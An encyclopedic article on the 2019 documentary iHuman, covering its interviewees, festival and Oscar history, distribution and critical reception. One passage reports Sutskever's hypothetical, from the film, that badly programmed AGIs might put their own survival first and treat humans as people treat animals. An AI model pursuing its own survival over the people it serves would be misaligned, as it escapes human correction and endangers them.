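# The documentary iHuman: its release and reception

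## What is iHuman, and who speaks in it?

*iHuman* is a 99-minute documentary from 2019 about artificial intelligence (AI), surveillance and political power. The Norwegian filmmaker Tonje Hessen Schei directed it, and UpNorth Film, the Oslo company she co-founded, produced it with Danish partners. It premiered that November at IDFA, the Amsterdam documentary festival. The film is mostly interviews with people who build AI systems, study them or object to what governments and companies do with them.

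Schei had been making documentaries since 1996. *Play Again* (2010) is about children's dependence on digital media, and *Drone* (2014) is about the CIA's secret drone war. *Drone* won the Amanda, Norway's national film award, according to the Norwegian Film Institute's *iHuman will have its World Premiere at IDFA*. In a 2021 discussion that Microsoft published, Schei said she got the idea for the AI film while working on *Drone*, when the autonomous weapons then in development "really terrified" her. She wanted the new film to be a wake-up call. By the time of the premiere she had spent "close to 5 years on the inside of the AI industry", she said in Business Doc Europe's *iHuman* interview. She did that work in the United States, Europe and China, according to her speaker's biography on Oslo Big Data Day's *Tonje Hessen Schei* page.

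Speakers in the film describe both present harms, from AI systems already in use in 2019, and speculative risks, from systems that did not yet exist. Critics have argued over how Schei combines them. The present harms include predictive policing, in which software sends officers back to neighbourhoods where they already make many arrests. The speculative risks come mainly from machines that would outperform people at everything. One speaker fears that such machines would treat people roughly as people treat animals.

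Most of the speculative risks depend on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine able to do any intellectual task that a person can. An interviewee expects the first AGIs to be very large data centres, full of specialised processors and using as much energy as 10 million homes. The film's definition of AGI is a little stronger than the usual one, a system that can do any human job, "but only better". Mollman (2023), in *Who is Ilya Sutskever*, reported that Sutskever, one of the film's main speakers, later distinguished AGI, which matches humans, from superintelligence, which outmatches them. One interviewee in the film also says that superintelligence could result if an AGI kept improving itself and left human intelligence far behind.

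### The subjects in order

According to 500 Days of Film's *iHuman* review, the film begins with a warning from physicist Stephen Hawking that success in creating AI would be the greatest event in human history and perhaps the last. Another physicist, Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, says early on that he is convinced AI will be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, says AI could cure diseases and lift everybody out of poverty, but the same technology could support a brutal global dictatorship.

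Schei then turns to data. Piroddi published the full dialogue in *iHuman (2019)* without speakers' names, but the order of subjects is easy to follow. Interviewees point out that AI already chooses what people see on Facebook, estimates how risky they are to insure and may read their job applications. One says that developers mostly build AI for "killing, spying, and brainwashing", meaning military systems, state surveillance and advertising.

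Michal Kosinski, a computational psychologist at Stanford University's business school, cites an IBM estimate that the average person left 500 megabytes of digital traces a day in 2012, and a forecast of 62 gigabytes a day for 2025. In his own research he used Facebook likes, language, credit card records and browsing histories, and he says he found each time that enough of this data allows accurate predictions of a person's behaviour and reveals intimate traits.

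The political use follows from the commercial one. A computer can work out which message each voter would like to hear, which no politician could do. The film's example is Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. Newsreaders report that it secretly harvested the personal information of 50 million Facebook users. The whistleblower Christopher Wylie describes programs that pulled in data, profiled people's personalities and looked for mental vulnerabilities to exploit. Kosinski says the company once claimed that its models drew on his work. He adds that hundreds of other companies target voters in the same way, and that journalists ask him how he feels about having elected Trump.

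The film next presents Google and Facebook as "high tech ad brokers". Their systems use what the companies know about a user to match that user with an advertiser. Because more attention means more advertising, the systems offer people more of what they liked before. Several speakers say this locks users into echo chambers and pushes whole countries towards political extremes. Schei pairs these remarks with news footage of Jair Bolsonaro's election in Brazil.

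A passage on policing begins with Palantir, a data analytics company that received early investment from the CIA's venture capital firm. A speaker describes how it combines records of where people live and work, whom they know and what they post, so that police or immigration authorities can find them. The passage also covers predictive policing, in which software uses crime records to predict where crime will happen and a police department sends officers there. But police in the United States stop Black and Hispanic people more often than white people, so the records are biased from the start. The arrests those officers make then enter the data as further evidence that the neighbourhood is dangerous, which the speaker calls a feedback loop. Another speaker describes networks of cameras and databases as a "surveillance time machine", because a government could go back five years and reconstruct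 the movements of somebody it had no reason to suspect at the time.

Before turning to China, the film covers Project Maven, an American military programme in which Google took part. Drones over Iraq and Afghanistan had gathered far more video than analysts could watch. A single sensor could film an entire city, and three teams of seven people, working constantly, got through 15% of the footage. In late 2017 the Defense Department secretly gave Google the task of training AI to identify targets in such images. Many Google employees, including some working on the project, knew nothing about it. When the story came out, some employees resigned and others signed a petition. Google's managers had described the contract as worth at most $9 million, but internal emails obtained by reporters showed that the company expected up to $250 million and hoped to qualify for defence contracts worth as much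 as $10 billion. The film then discusses weapons that would choose their own targets, which one interviewee considers "very close".

In China, Schei films a company whose face recognition platform has 300,000 developers, many of them making selfie apps. Its staff explain that a camera can estimate shoppers' age, sex and emotions, and track their eyes to see which product holds their attention. Interviewees then describe how the state uses similar tools. They say the social credit system extends the idea of a credit rating to political reliability. People with a poor record may find out only when they try to buy a plane ticket or enrol a child in school.

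The longest example is Xinjiang, the north-western region where Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live. A speaker who had spent one or two years investigating surveillance in China describes the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a predictive policing program that lists people for the authorities to send to political re-education. The speaker also mentions face recognition cameras, checkpoints, body scanners and QR codes outside people's homes, and says that 13 million people live under these conditions. Another speaker cites a United Nations report that between 200,000 and one million Uyghurs have disappeared into the re-education camps. A former Google employee reads from a resignation letter over Dragonfly, the company's plan for a censored search engine in China, and worries that it would also have exposed Chinese users to surveillance.

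Schei discusses AGI at several points in the film rather than in a chapter of its own. She introduces it in the opening minutes and returns to it after the section on polarisation and again after the one on weapons. She also gives it most of the last part of the film, after sections on the race between China and the United States and on deepfakes (fabricated videos of real people).

### The main speakers

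The British Council's *iHuman* entry lists Jürgen Schmidhuber, Sutskever and Kosinski as the principal cast. Kosinski says the most about the systems of the time. Besides his work on Facebook data, he shows research in which software distinguished gay from straight people in photographs of their faces more accurately than human judges did. He presents this as a warning, since a government could use the same methods to look for atheists or members of the opposition. He has received death threats over this research, and he concedes that his warning may also give some people new ideas. He concludes that privacy is already gone and that societies should prepare for a "Post-Privacy Age".

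Sutskever was co-founder and chief scientist of OpenAI, the American company that released ChatGPT three years after the film's premiere. He left in May 2024, according to TIME's *Ilya Sutskever*. In the film he says AI will solve unemployment, disease and poverty but also bring new problems: fake news will become "a million times worse", cyberattacks will be more extreme, and weapons will be fully automated. He thinks AI also has the potential to create "infinitely stable dictatorships", a phrase he doesn't explain. He expects dramatically more intelligent systems within 10 or 15 years.

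Near the end of the film, Sutskever makes its fullest argument for a speculative risk, using a comparison with animals. He says the beliefs and desires of the first AGIs will matter enormously, because if developers fail to program them correctly, natural selection will favour systems that put their own survival first. Such systems need not hate anybody. People are fond of animals, he says, but do not ask their permission to build a highway between two cities, and he thinks autonomous AGIs would by default treat people the same way. A race to build AGI first leaves developers less time to ensure that it cares about humans, so he would like several countries to build it together. He also thinks it "pretty likely" that solar panels and data centres will one day cover the whole surface of the Earth. He expects the future to be good for the AIs in any case, and says "it would be nice if it would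 be good for humans as well."

Schmidhuber is the film's optimist. Deutsche Telekom's *Video-Interview with Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber, often described as the father of AI* introduced him in 2017 as co-director of IDSIA, a Swiss AI research institute. His laboratories developed long short-term memory, a type of neural network that phones came to use for speech recognition and translation. He says it runs on almost one billion iPhones and more than two billion Android phones. He calls such applications useful by-products. Since boyhood he has wanted to build a machine that learns to become smarter than he is, so that he can retire and leave the remaining problems to it. To do this, the machine must be able to improve how it learns. It must also be curious, and he shows a robot that he wants to learn about the world as a baby does, by asking its own questions. He accepts that a machine free to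 invent its own tasks is hard to predict.

He says he does "not really" feel responsible for what may come of this, and that Einstein's parents could not have known what their son would do either. He describes himself as not "a very human-centric person" and as a stepping stone in the universe's evolution towards higher complexity. He finds beauty in the thought that AIs will one day spread through space where humans cannot follow.

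IDFA's *iHuman* page contrasts him with two "more cautious voices": Kara Swisher, a technology journalist and co-founder of the news site Recode, and Philip Alston, a human rights lawyer who was then the United Nations Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights. Much of the criticism in the film comes from their fields. On the business side, interviewees say that technology began as a democratising force and that companies then designed their products to be addictive, like "a slot machine of attention". On the legal side, one interviewee warns that a president with autonomous weapons could ignore international law, and another says that AI must not become "a rights-free zone". Věra Jourová, a European Commissioner, asks what Josef Mengele, the Auschwitz doctor who selected prisoners for death, would have done with face recognition.

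The speakers disagree about whether rules can work. One compares AI to fire, which keeps people warm but also kills them, and concludes that AI's advantages are too great for anyone to stop its development. This speaker finds the idea of regulation attractive but thinks scientists are too curious to obey it and armies too afraid of falling behind. In the closing minutes, other interviewees call for international governance and a ban on turning AI into a weapon.

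### Form and label

No presenter appears on screen. Schei cuts between interviews, news clips, scenes in laboratories and offices, and old product launches such as Windows 95 and the first iPhone. An animated figure that represents AI develops during the film. Theodor Groeneboom of the Norwegian effects studio Rebel Unit explained in Stash's *“iHuman” A.I Awakening Doc Sequences by Rebel Unit* that Schei's production team wanted an abstract picture of a fictional AI character awakening. His team began with small seeds that grow into complex structures, then moved towards human-like forms without making the character too human.

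One Room With A View (2020) likened the result to a monster by H. R. Giger, who designed the creature in *Alien*. The same reviewer compared Olav Øyehaug's score to Trent Reznor and Atticus Ross, known for dark electronic film music, attempting *Dunkirk*. In *iHuman (2019)*, Taylor (2020) called the soundtrack eerie.

The companies that sold the film marketed it as a "political thriller". Cinephil's *iHUMAN* page describes a thriller about AI's creeping expansion "under an illusion of democracy and freedom of choice", and ROCO Films' *iHuman* page, written for American buyers, calls the film an "explosive real-life political thriller". An early proposal on Good Pitch's *iHUMAN* page does not use the label. In it, the filmmakers promised to show AI improving health care and helping to meet the United Nations' sustainability goals, alongside concerns about misuse, and they planned to use AI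 in making the film.

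## How did the film reach its audiences?

*iHuman* premiered at IDFA on Saturday 23 November 2019. Business Doc Europe noted that it was in Frontlight, the festival's section for documentaries on pressing current issues. Its main sales agent was Cinephil. A sales agent sells a film's rights to broadcasters and distributors, country by country. Cinephil later advertised the film with a line by Damon Wise of *Variety*, who had reported that more than 700 people attended a 10 a.m. Sunday screening.

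The Sunday screening was almost certainly a second one, held the morning after the Saturday premiere. Business Doc Europe's *From Moscow to Amsterdam for AI* (2019) describes a screening on the 24th. According to the Norwegian Film Institute, the festival ran from 20 November to 1 December, so the only other Sunday was its closing day. Chicken & Egg Films, an American organisation that supports women documentary makers and gave Schei an award in 2020, mentions sold-out theatres, which also suggests more than one screening.

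Edward Snowden, the former American intelligence contractor who exposed mass surveillance programmes in 2013, joined Schei by Skype from Moscow after the 24 November screening. The investigative journalist Lee Fang and the human rights lawyer Ben Wizner also took part, as did Jack Poulson, a former Google employee who appears in the film. Snowden said some of the film was difficult for him to watch, because its data scientists talked "almost with a sense of glee" about how many gigabytes each person produces. He said the phones in the audience's pockets were constantly communicating with outside services and collecting their owners' locations and contacts. He added that the phones could also use Bluetooth to identify the devices of strangers on the same bus without their consent.

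Wizner worried less about computers overtaking people than about people "becoming as stupid as computers". He was thinking of job applicants and students who learn to write whatever will score well with the software that screens their CVs and marks their exams. In Business Doc Europe's account, the guests discussed only present harms and did not mention AGI.

On Monday 25 November the film screened in Geneva at a yearly United Nations meeting on how companies affect human rights. The United Nations' *2019 UN Forum on Business and Human Rights* (2019) lists the screening in the cinema of the Palais des Nations, with a subtitle the organisers added, "Artificial Intelligence & Facing a New World Order". Five other sessions started at the same time, including one on whether states should make human rights rules for companies mandatory. The United Nations' *8th Session* (2019) allots 90 minutes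 to the 99-minute film, so delegates either saw a shorter version or stayed past the end of the slot. The screening reached people who work on regulation, but it was one session in a three-day forum and does not show that the UN endorsed what the film's speakers say.

### The 2020 festivals

Cinephil lists 22 festivals for the film, all in 2020 except IDFA and Black Nights in Tallinn. The Tromsø festival in northern Norway included it in its January programme. The Göteborg festival in Sweden put it in its Nordic Light section and billed the showing as the Nordic premiere, although Tromsø's festival comes slightly earlier in the month.

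At the HUMAN International Documentary Film Festival in Oslo, the film won a prize that one of its two sales agents, Cinephil, calls Best Norwegian Documentary and the other, ROCO Films, calls an audience award. Cinephil is almost certainly right. The festival's *Competitions and Winners 2018* gives the formal name of its Norwegian prize, first presented that year, as the HUMAN Award for Best Norwegian Documentary. Its *Competitions and Awards* describes one competition for Norwegian films and another for international films about human rights, with no audience prize in either.

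The award is decided by a small jury rather than a public vote. Up to ten new Norwegian documentaries compete for it. The winner receives 50,000 kroner and qualifies for an Amanda nomination. Schei's company, UpNorth Film, had also produced the first winner, *Golden Dawn Girls*.

The pandemic then began to affect festivals. The Geneva human rights festival, FIFDH, had selected *iHuman* for its reportage competition. Its 2020 programme lists two showings, on 8 March in a city cinema and on 10 March in the exhibition dome at CERN, the particle physics laboratory. According to FIFDH (2020), the juries were watching the films remotely by the time of the awards. The World Organisation Against Torture's prize in that competition went to another film, *Délit de solidarité*.

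CPH:DOX, the Copenhagen documentary festival, moved much of its March programme online, as Filmmaker Magazine's *A System of Turnkey Tyranny…* reported. People in Denmark could watch *iHuman* at home throughout the festival. Schei had caught the coronavirus but sent word that she was fine, "under the circumstances", according to Business Doc Europe's *CPH:DOX. What Ed said* (2020). On 23 March Snowden appeared again, in a live-streamed conversation with Henrik Moltke, science and technology correspondent of the Danish broadcaster DR. Filmmaker Magazine called the talk "loosely tied" to the film, and much of it was about the pandemic. Snowden thought that people might never regain rights they gave up in a panic, even though he expected the virus to be gone in two years.

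When the talk turned to the film, Snowden gave the research on faces and sexual orientation that Kosinski presents in it as an example of how AI "is promising a lot of things that are not possible". As he described it, a program takes photographs of people who have stated a certain orientation, puts everybody else in a second group, and then gives each new face a probability of belonging to the first. He thought this amounted to a stereotype with a number attached, and that no computer could read a person's innermost thoughts.

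He still found the research chilling, because large institutions favor efficiency. He argued that free societies make policing inefficient on purpose, for instance by requiring warrants, and that a program that labels somebody "probably a criminal" removes that protection. He also opposed having technology companies remove misinformation, and said Facebook would eventually use that authority for its own benefit.

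Schei was also giving interviews at the time. In Business Doc Europe's *CPH:DOX. iHuman* (2020), she said that AI might help find cures for diseases, and that she had met people from Amnesty and Unicef who hoped to use it in their work. But she thought its problems far outweighed these benefits, and that societies should solve the main ones before building AI into their structures. Her position is much stricter than that of most people in her film, several of whom think nobody can stop the technology.

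The organisers of the Thessaloniki festival listed no physical screenings of *iHuman*. DOCVILLE, in Belgium, waited and then opened its cinemas with limited seating, becoming one of the first large festivals in the country to meet in person after the lockdown. It drew 80% of the previous year's visitors, according to DOCVILLE (2020). Its audience gave *iHuman* 4.4 out of 5, which placed the film only fifteenth in the audience vote, so high marks were evidently common. In 2021 the World Village Festival in Helsinki offered the film online, along with an interview with Schei by the journalist Anna Cadia. The interview was produced by Pohjoismainen kulttuuripiste, a Nordic cultural centre, and Fingo, an association of Finnish development organisations.

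### Screenings for policymakers

Schei's team wanted officials and companies to see the film as well as festival audiences. Think-Film Impact Production was a co-producer, and Cinephil credits its founder, Danielle Turkov Wilson, as impact producer, the person who plans how a documentary can influence politics or public debate. Sabrina Buckwalter was the outreach producer. The campaign's organisers arranged panel debates around the film at the Berlin and Cannes festivals.

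The AI Policy Observatory of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that issues guidance on economic policy, held an online event with Schei. The other speakers included Julie Brill, then a Microsoft executive; Paul Nemitz of the European Commission; and Jack Clark, who worked on policy at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic. The OECD called the event a virtual screening but advertised clips from the film and a discussion in its invitation, so guests may not have seen the whole film there. Events like these reached few people compared with a television broadcast, but they brought Schei into conversation with some of the companies and regulators that speakers in her film criticise.

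### Cinemas and the Oscars

The producers made the film for both cinema and television, according to the British Council. Euforia Film handled it in Norway. Modern Films released it in Britain from 10 December 2020, Human Rights Day, and the timing prompted a round of British reviews. Cinemas were still under pandemic restrictions, and many distributors had turned to virtual cinema releases, which were online screenings sold through cinemas. Bertha DocHouse, a London documentary cinema, followed its screening with a live online discussion between Schei and the journalist Timothy Revell, which it published as *iHuman Q&A*.

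The film also qualified for the 2021 Oscars, which meant that it met the entry rules, before any voter had judged it. In January 2021 the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences announced that 238 documentaries were eligible (*ANIMATED, DOCUMENTARY AND INTERNATIONAL FEATURE FILMS ELIGIBLE FOR 93RD OSCARS® ANNOUNCED*, 2021). Hipes and Carey (2021) listed them all, including *iHuman*, in *Oscars* and noted that the previous record was 170.

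Oscar documentary entries rose because, with cinemas closed, the Academy let films qualify by playing at festivals, even virtual ones, and relaxed its demands for a cinema run, according to TheWrap's *Oscars Documentary Race Tops 200 Entries to Shatter Old Record*. *iHuman* was in the members' online screening room before the Academy added 93 more films in December 2020, which brought the total to 215. The Academy assigned each voter a random set to watch. TheWrap expected those sets to exceed 40 films, so each entry had roughly a one in five chance of being assigned to a given voter.

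Members of the Academy's documentary branch then voted for a shortlist of 15, and later for the nominees. *Time*, *Crip Camp* and *Gunda* were among the films that advanced, according to TheWrap's *‘Crip Camp,’ ‘Time,’ ‘Gunda’ Make Oscars Documentary Shortlist*. *iHuman* was not shortlisted, so it could not be nominated. Two better-known films on related subjects also missed the shortlist: *Coded Bias*, about prejudice in face recognition, and *The Social Dilemma*, about the design of social media.

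### Money, sales and television

Public bodies, foundations and broadcasters financed the film. Cinephil names the Norwegian Film Institute, Arts Council Norway, the European Union's Creative Europe Media programme, two regional film funds and the free speech foundation Fritt Ord. Another backer, Stiftelsen Ship-Ring, had helped to pay for the HUMAN festival's prize in 2018. The broadcasters were Norway's public broadcaster NRK, the German public broadcaster ZDF and the Franco-German cultural channel ARTE. Broadcasters that help finance a documentary usually pay part of its costs during production in return for the right to show it. The film therefore had television outlets in Norway, Germany and France before its premiere.

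The producers divided the rights outside Norway between two companies. ROCO Films took the United States, and Cinephil, based in Tel Aviv, took every other country. The British Council also lists the heads of both companies, Annie Roney and Philippa Kowarsky, as executive producers. They therefore had an interest in the film's success as producers as well as sellers, which is a reason to check their publicity against other sources, as with the prize in Oslo.

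ARTE streamed the film on arte.tv under a longer French title, *iHuman – L'intelligence artificielle et nous* ("Artificial Intelligence and Us"). ActuIA, a French news site about AI, introduced it as a film about whether AI will replace humanity. ARTE's German description, which TheTVDB reproduces, describes it as a documentary about AI, power and social control. French viewers may therefore have expected a film about speculative risks, and German viewers one about something closer to present harms.

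The film's length varies by outlet. IDFA showed 99 minutes, ARTE streamed 96 and Cinephil advertises 95. These small differences may be technical, since European television often plays films at 25 frames a second instead of the cinema's 24, which would shorten 99 minutes to about 95. ROCO Films also offers versions of 90 and 60 minutes. The 60-minute version leaves out more than a third of the 99-minute film, so a class that watches it sees a noticeably different selection of Schei's material.

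In 2026, ROCO Films was still licensing the film to schools, universities and other groups. An organiser can buy either the right to hold a public screening, which comes with a DVD, or a link for an online screening, which works for 72 hours. Institutions can subscribe to the film through a partner service, Film Platform, and teachers can buy a DVD for classroom use only. Apple TV also listed the film in its Irish store in March 2025.

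## What did reviewers praise, and how strong was the praise?

Most critics recommended the film, often with reservations, and they praised the interviews more than anything else. Much of the English-language press coverage appeared in 2020, as the film went from festivals to online screenings. Cath Clarke gave it three stars out of five in *The Guardian* on 8 December, two days before the British release. The review site Rotten Tomatoes quotes Clarke's judgement that Schei's "real coup here is the range and calibre of her interviews".

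To sell the film, Cinephil quotes a different sentence of Clarke's, that *iHuman* "helpfully gathers all the strands together into one apocalyptic package". "Helpfully" is a compliment to Schei for organising a scattered subject. "Apocalyptic" is more ambiguous, since it could be a complaint about the tone. Cinephil leaves out Clarke's three-star rating, so a television buyer could easily think Clarke liked the film more than the rating suggests.

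The other press quotations that Cinephil chose contain little opinion. Damon Wise's *Variety* report on the crowded Sunday screening offers one word of opinion, "gripping". Matt Grobar's line from the trade site Deadline, "A political thriller about artificial intelligence, power and social control", only describes the film. SKonMovies, a blog that covered the film at the 2020 Hot Docs festival, quotes the same phrase as an existing description, so Grobar was probably repeating publicity. Allie Gregory of the Canadian magazine *Exclaim!* does give an opinion, crediting Schei with "a complex portrait of the world".

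In a July 2020 review for Indian Country Today, a news outlet about Native American affairs, Vincent Schilling gave the film 9.2 out of 10 and called it "informative, terrifying, disturbing and yet, incredibly fascinating". Schilling added that phones, laptops and security cameras would never look the same again. Schilling was reacting to present harms, since people already owned these devices.

Taylor gave the film four stars in *Filmuforia* and found it "well-paced and good-looking". Taylor thought Sutskever one of the most persuasive speakers and called Kosinski a "good guy" who wants to protect people from algorithms that read their intimate motivations. The review ends with the hopeful point that AI has made people reconsider what being human means.

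Taylor's praise for Schei's "impressive access" deserves less weight than the review's star rating. The first three sentences of the review match IDFA's catalogue note word for word, as does much of its description of the speakers and the animation. IDFA had already advertised "great access to influential voices". Taylor may have taken the wording from the catalogue or from a press kit that both texts drew on. Taylor also calls Sutskever a "psychographic specialist", a label that would suit Kosinski, who predicts personality from data.

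Several critics admired the film for frightening them. 500 Days of Film called it terrifying and praised its knowledgeable speakers, tense score and "stunning (and unsettling)" animation. The review also said the film can feel "overwhelmingly bleak at times", but found some hope in its closing calls for regulation and international governance. Camden Ferrell's *iHUMAN* (2020), a review for Disappointment Media, defended the fear most plainly: "It's worrying, but it's supposed to be." Neither critic checked a figure or a forecast from the film against an outside source, so their reviews show how the film made them feel but not whether its speakers are right.

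### Too much in 99 minutes

Ferrell gave the film 3.5 out of 5 and called it "a decent starting point". Ferrell thought the passages on face recognition, and on how somebody could use it against the public, were among the best. The interviews were "hit or miss", with Schmidhuber really interesting but some of the others adding little. Ferrell's larger complaint was that Schei tried to cover so much of AI and modern technology that some sections felt superficial, and that the film could have run well over two hours without losing momentum.

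The blog Volse also said that an hour and a half limits how deep a film can go. ROCO Films' 60-minute version for schools makes this problem worse, unless its editors cut whole subjects to leave room for the rest.

David Kempler's *iHuman Review*, for Big Picture Big Sound, criticizes the opening as "a bit light on production values", with talking heads going back and forth, but says the film then gains momentum until it becomes "a pretty frightening outlook". Kempler's main conclusion is that the United States, by turning against science, will lose to China and become "the latest empire to crash and burn". He also says that the film makes its point about technological competition "without explicitly delving into politics", although Schei includes Trump's campaign, Bolsonaro's election and the camps in Xinjiang.

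Critics also disagreed about the film's looks. Barbara Majsa, whose review Rotten Tomatoes also quotes, described "mainly static talking-head interviews" but found the film engaging and powerful. 500 Days of Film wrote that "beautifully cinematic sequences" balanced the interviews.

A more serious reservation is that the film offers little that is new. Take One Cinema warned that it offered nothing new to people who had kept up with the many documentaries on data mining and surveillance. Cinema Bang said much the same about anybody with "half an idea" of how Amazon, Netflix and Google use algorithms to target individuals. Volse found no surprises for people who had followed the technology industry. SKonMovies went furthest, saying that others had already raised all of the film's concerns "countless times before".

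These sites are small, but their agreement is some evidence for the complaint, because they differed widely in how much they liked the film. Three of the four reviewers were mainly thinking of present harms: data collection, targeted advertising, and the power of a few companies. By 2020, newspapers had already been writing about Cambridge Analytica for two years. The complaint is weaker for the AGI passages. Few viewers in 2020 would have heard OpenAI's chief scientist explain why a powerful AI might treat people as people treat animals, and Take One Cinema devoted a paragraph to that comparison.

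Take One Cinema also wrote that the film "niftily ties everything together", which is close to what Clarke meant by gathering the strands. Critics valued *iHuman* as an introduction, which fits with the complaint, since introductions usually disappoint people who know the subject. Schei wanted the film to be a wake-up call, and a general audience matters more for that than an expert one. ROCO Films promises buyers "unique insight into the minds that are leading the revolution", but few of these reviews support a claim that strong.

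### The Rotten Tomatoes score

Rotten Tomatoes gives *iHuman* a score of 60%, which is the share of reviews that the site counts as positive. The score doesn't measure how strong the praise was, so Schilling's 9.2 out of 10 counts the same as a mild recommendation.

The number of reviews is also very small. An earlier version of the film's Rotten Tomatoes page lists four reviews beside the 60% score, which is impossible because two positive reviews would make 50% and three would make 75%. A later version shows the same score with five reviews, which works if three are positive. The added review is by Eddie Harrison of Film Authority, who gave the film four out of five and called it "a more-than-worthwhile watch". Perhaps the site included Harrison's review in the score before adding it to the list. If so, and if it counted as positive, the film's score without it was 50%.

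Two of the five must then count as negative, though none of the excerpts is hostile. The most likely candidates are the two three-star reviews, by Clarke and by Calum Cooper of In Their Own League. Cooper called the film "nothing if not thought-provoking" and thought it would satisfy people curious about the subject. If a site counts reviews like these as negative, its percentage will make a film look more divisive than it was.

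A score of 60% is also the lowest at which Rotten Tomatoes labels a film "Fresh" rather than "Rotten". With only five reviews, *iHuman* would move to 40% or 80% if one critic changed their mind. The critics' ratings are more informative. Four of the five reviews include one, and they average 7.3 on a ten-point scale. Adding Taylor's four stars and Ferrell's 3.5 brings the average to about 7.4. Six ratings is a small sample, and critics use stars differently, but the ratings suggest that most reviewers thought the film was good and few thought it exceptional.

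The site has too few public ratings to show an audience score. Its one written audience review gives the film two stars out of five. The viewer had hoped for a documentary about AGI but called the film a "political scare-piece", and complained of five minutes of opening credits and long gaps filled by ominous music. One version of the page dates the review to February 2022 and the other to January 2023. Both list the film's original language as Chinese, but Business Doc Europe correctly describes it as an English-language Norwegian film.

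Neither Rotten Tomatoes nor Cinephil quotes a Norwegian newspaper or broadcaster, so the score doesn't show how the film was received in Norway. The Norwegian publication Ny Tid shared the foreign critics' interest in the speakers and wrote of extraordinary statements from prominent experts.

### Access to insiders

Schei did well at getting access to important insiders. She interviewed Sutskever, who was helping to run one of the leading AI laboratories, and a European Commissioner, and a Chinese face recognition company let her film its staff. Taylor also mentions Salil Shetty of Amnesty International, and 500 Days of Film quotes the mathematician Silvija Seres: "When somebody controls what you read, they also control what you think".

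ROCO Films calls the access "unprecedented", which is harder to accept. Swisher interviewed technology executives for a living, and Tegmark and Alston often spoke in public as part of their work. Schmidhuber had already given Deutsche Telekom a filmed interview in 2017. Clarke's wording is more careful, since "range and calibre" describes the group Schei brought together without implying that nobody else could have reached them.

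Google and Facebook, two of the companies that the film criticises most, did not take part. According to Cinema Bang, a caption at the end states that both refused to comment. The reviewer thought this only confirmed "the one-sidedness of iHUMAN", because most of the interviewees already seemed suspicious of AI. Volse, by contrast, thought the film's strength was that it "does not try to hide either side".

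Cinema Bang's use of the caption is a little unfair. If Schei asked the companies and they refused, they are responsible for their absence, and telling the audience about it is good practice. The gap still matters, because the film's account of Google and Facebook comes from former employees, whistleblowers, journalists and lawyers, and nobody inside either company explains or defends how it chooses what users see. The film does include people who were trying to build AGI, so Schei had better access on the speculative risks than on many of the present harms, though the Chinese company is an exception.

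Some journalists also misjudged the position of one of the main insiders. Take One Cinema calls OpenAI "Elon Musk's AI research company", and Business Doc Europe writes of "Elon Musk's OpenAI". Musk co-founded it in 2015 but left its board in February 2018, 21 months before the premiere. Huddleston (2018), in *Elon Musk Is Leaving the Board of an AI Safety Group*, reported that OpenAI said Musk was leaving to avoid conflicts with his work at Tesla.

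OpenAI later published a timeline, during a legal dispute with Musk, that describes a fight over control. According to the timeline, Musk demanded majority ownership and the post of chief executive in 2017, OpenAI refused, and in January 2018 he predicted that OpenAI would certainly fail unless it merged into Tesla. OpenAI had an interest in telling the story this way, but both accounts give the same month for his departure.

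Mistaking OpenAI for one of Musk's companies matters because it leads readers to wonder about Musk's motives, and they may never consider Sutskever's interests. Sutskever warns in the film that a race to build AGI would leave too little time for safety, and his own employer was one of the competitors. In March 2019, eight months before the premiere, OpenAI had announced a "capped-profit" company inside its nonprofit.

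Volse liked that Schei let the interviewees speak "more or less freely". This works with Schmidhuber, because the audience can judge his remarks about responsibility without a presenter's help. It works less well when a speaker makes a technical claim or a forecast. When Sutskever spoke of "infinitely stable dictatorships", the film needed a follow-up question about how AI would keep a dictator in power for ever. Kosinski describes his own research on faces, and Snowden's objections to it came at a festival months after the premiere.

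Schei's own opinions help explain this. Business Doc Europe asked her who was more deluded, the millions who expect humans to stay in charge or the scientists who expect machines to replace them. She said she did not see the people in her film as delusional. After her years among them, she believed that AI would be as smart as humans or smarter "very soon".

She was far more critical of their position in society. She described the people with power over AI as "a very few, very young, extremely rich white men" and worried that programmers who had spent most of their lives in front of screens had a narrow view of the world. She also spoke of a "revenge of the nerds". So she distrusted the industry's motives but largely accepted its forecasts, which gave her less reason to ask how the speakers arrived at them.

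## Is the film alarmist, and does it confuse present harms with speculative ones?

Critics who objected to *iHuman* made three different complaints, sometimes in the same review. Some found the film too gloomy. Others thought Schei had combined present harms and speculative risks badly. The Norwegian publication Ny Tid objected that speakers repeatedly call AI unstoppable without being challenged. These complaints need separate answers, because a film's tone doesn't determine whether it is accurate or whether it distinguishes existing harms from possible ones.

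### Tone and balance

Amber Wilkinson reviewed the film for the trade publication *Screen Daily* and called it "a solid introduction to the topic". But Wilkinson felt that the worst case was "being explored at all points", and thought the "portentous" sound design and score added to this impression. Wilkinson's example of speculation is Kosinski's claim that computers can read people's sexuality and even their politics from their faces, which would be a concern "if true". This example is more useful than a general complaint about gloom because other researchers can check the claim, and several have.

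One Room With A View thought the film worked as much like a horror film as a documentary. Its reviewer wrote that climate documentaries usually show a way to avoid disaster and films about the internet recommend unplugging, but *iHuman* has "no call to action". 500 Days of Film found "an urgent call to action" in the same film. Both reviews are partly right. The film closes with calls for regulation, which is a job for governments, but it offers little help to viewers who want to do something themselves.

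The Canadian journalist Carsten Knox, in Halifax Bloggers' *#LDF2020 Review — iHuman* (2020), complained of "dour doomsaying" and of theory in place of real examples. The complaint about examples is weak, because Knox himself mentions biased police data, Google's defence work and surveillance in China, all of which were real when Schei made the film. He also noticed that the filmmakers include a remark that people don't welcome bad news, which gives them a reply to anyone who finds the film too bleak. He proposed meeting again in 10 or 20 years to see whether the worst cases had come true.

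Cinema Bang had guessed Schei's opinions from her earlier films and wanted "a balanced discussion" instead of people predicting something like *The Terminator*. The film does include an optimist, Schmidhuber, and both Tegmark and Sutskever talk about curing diseases. But Schmidhuber's optimism is itself unsettling. Ny Tid compared him to Dr. Ford, the engineer in the television series *Westworld* who quietly plans a rebellion among his own robots. More time for a speaker like him would not have made the film feel more balanced. A speaker who doubted that AGI was coming might have, but none of these reviews mentions one.

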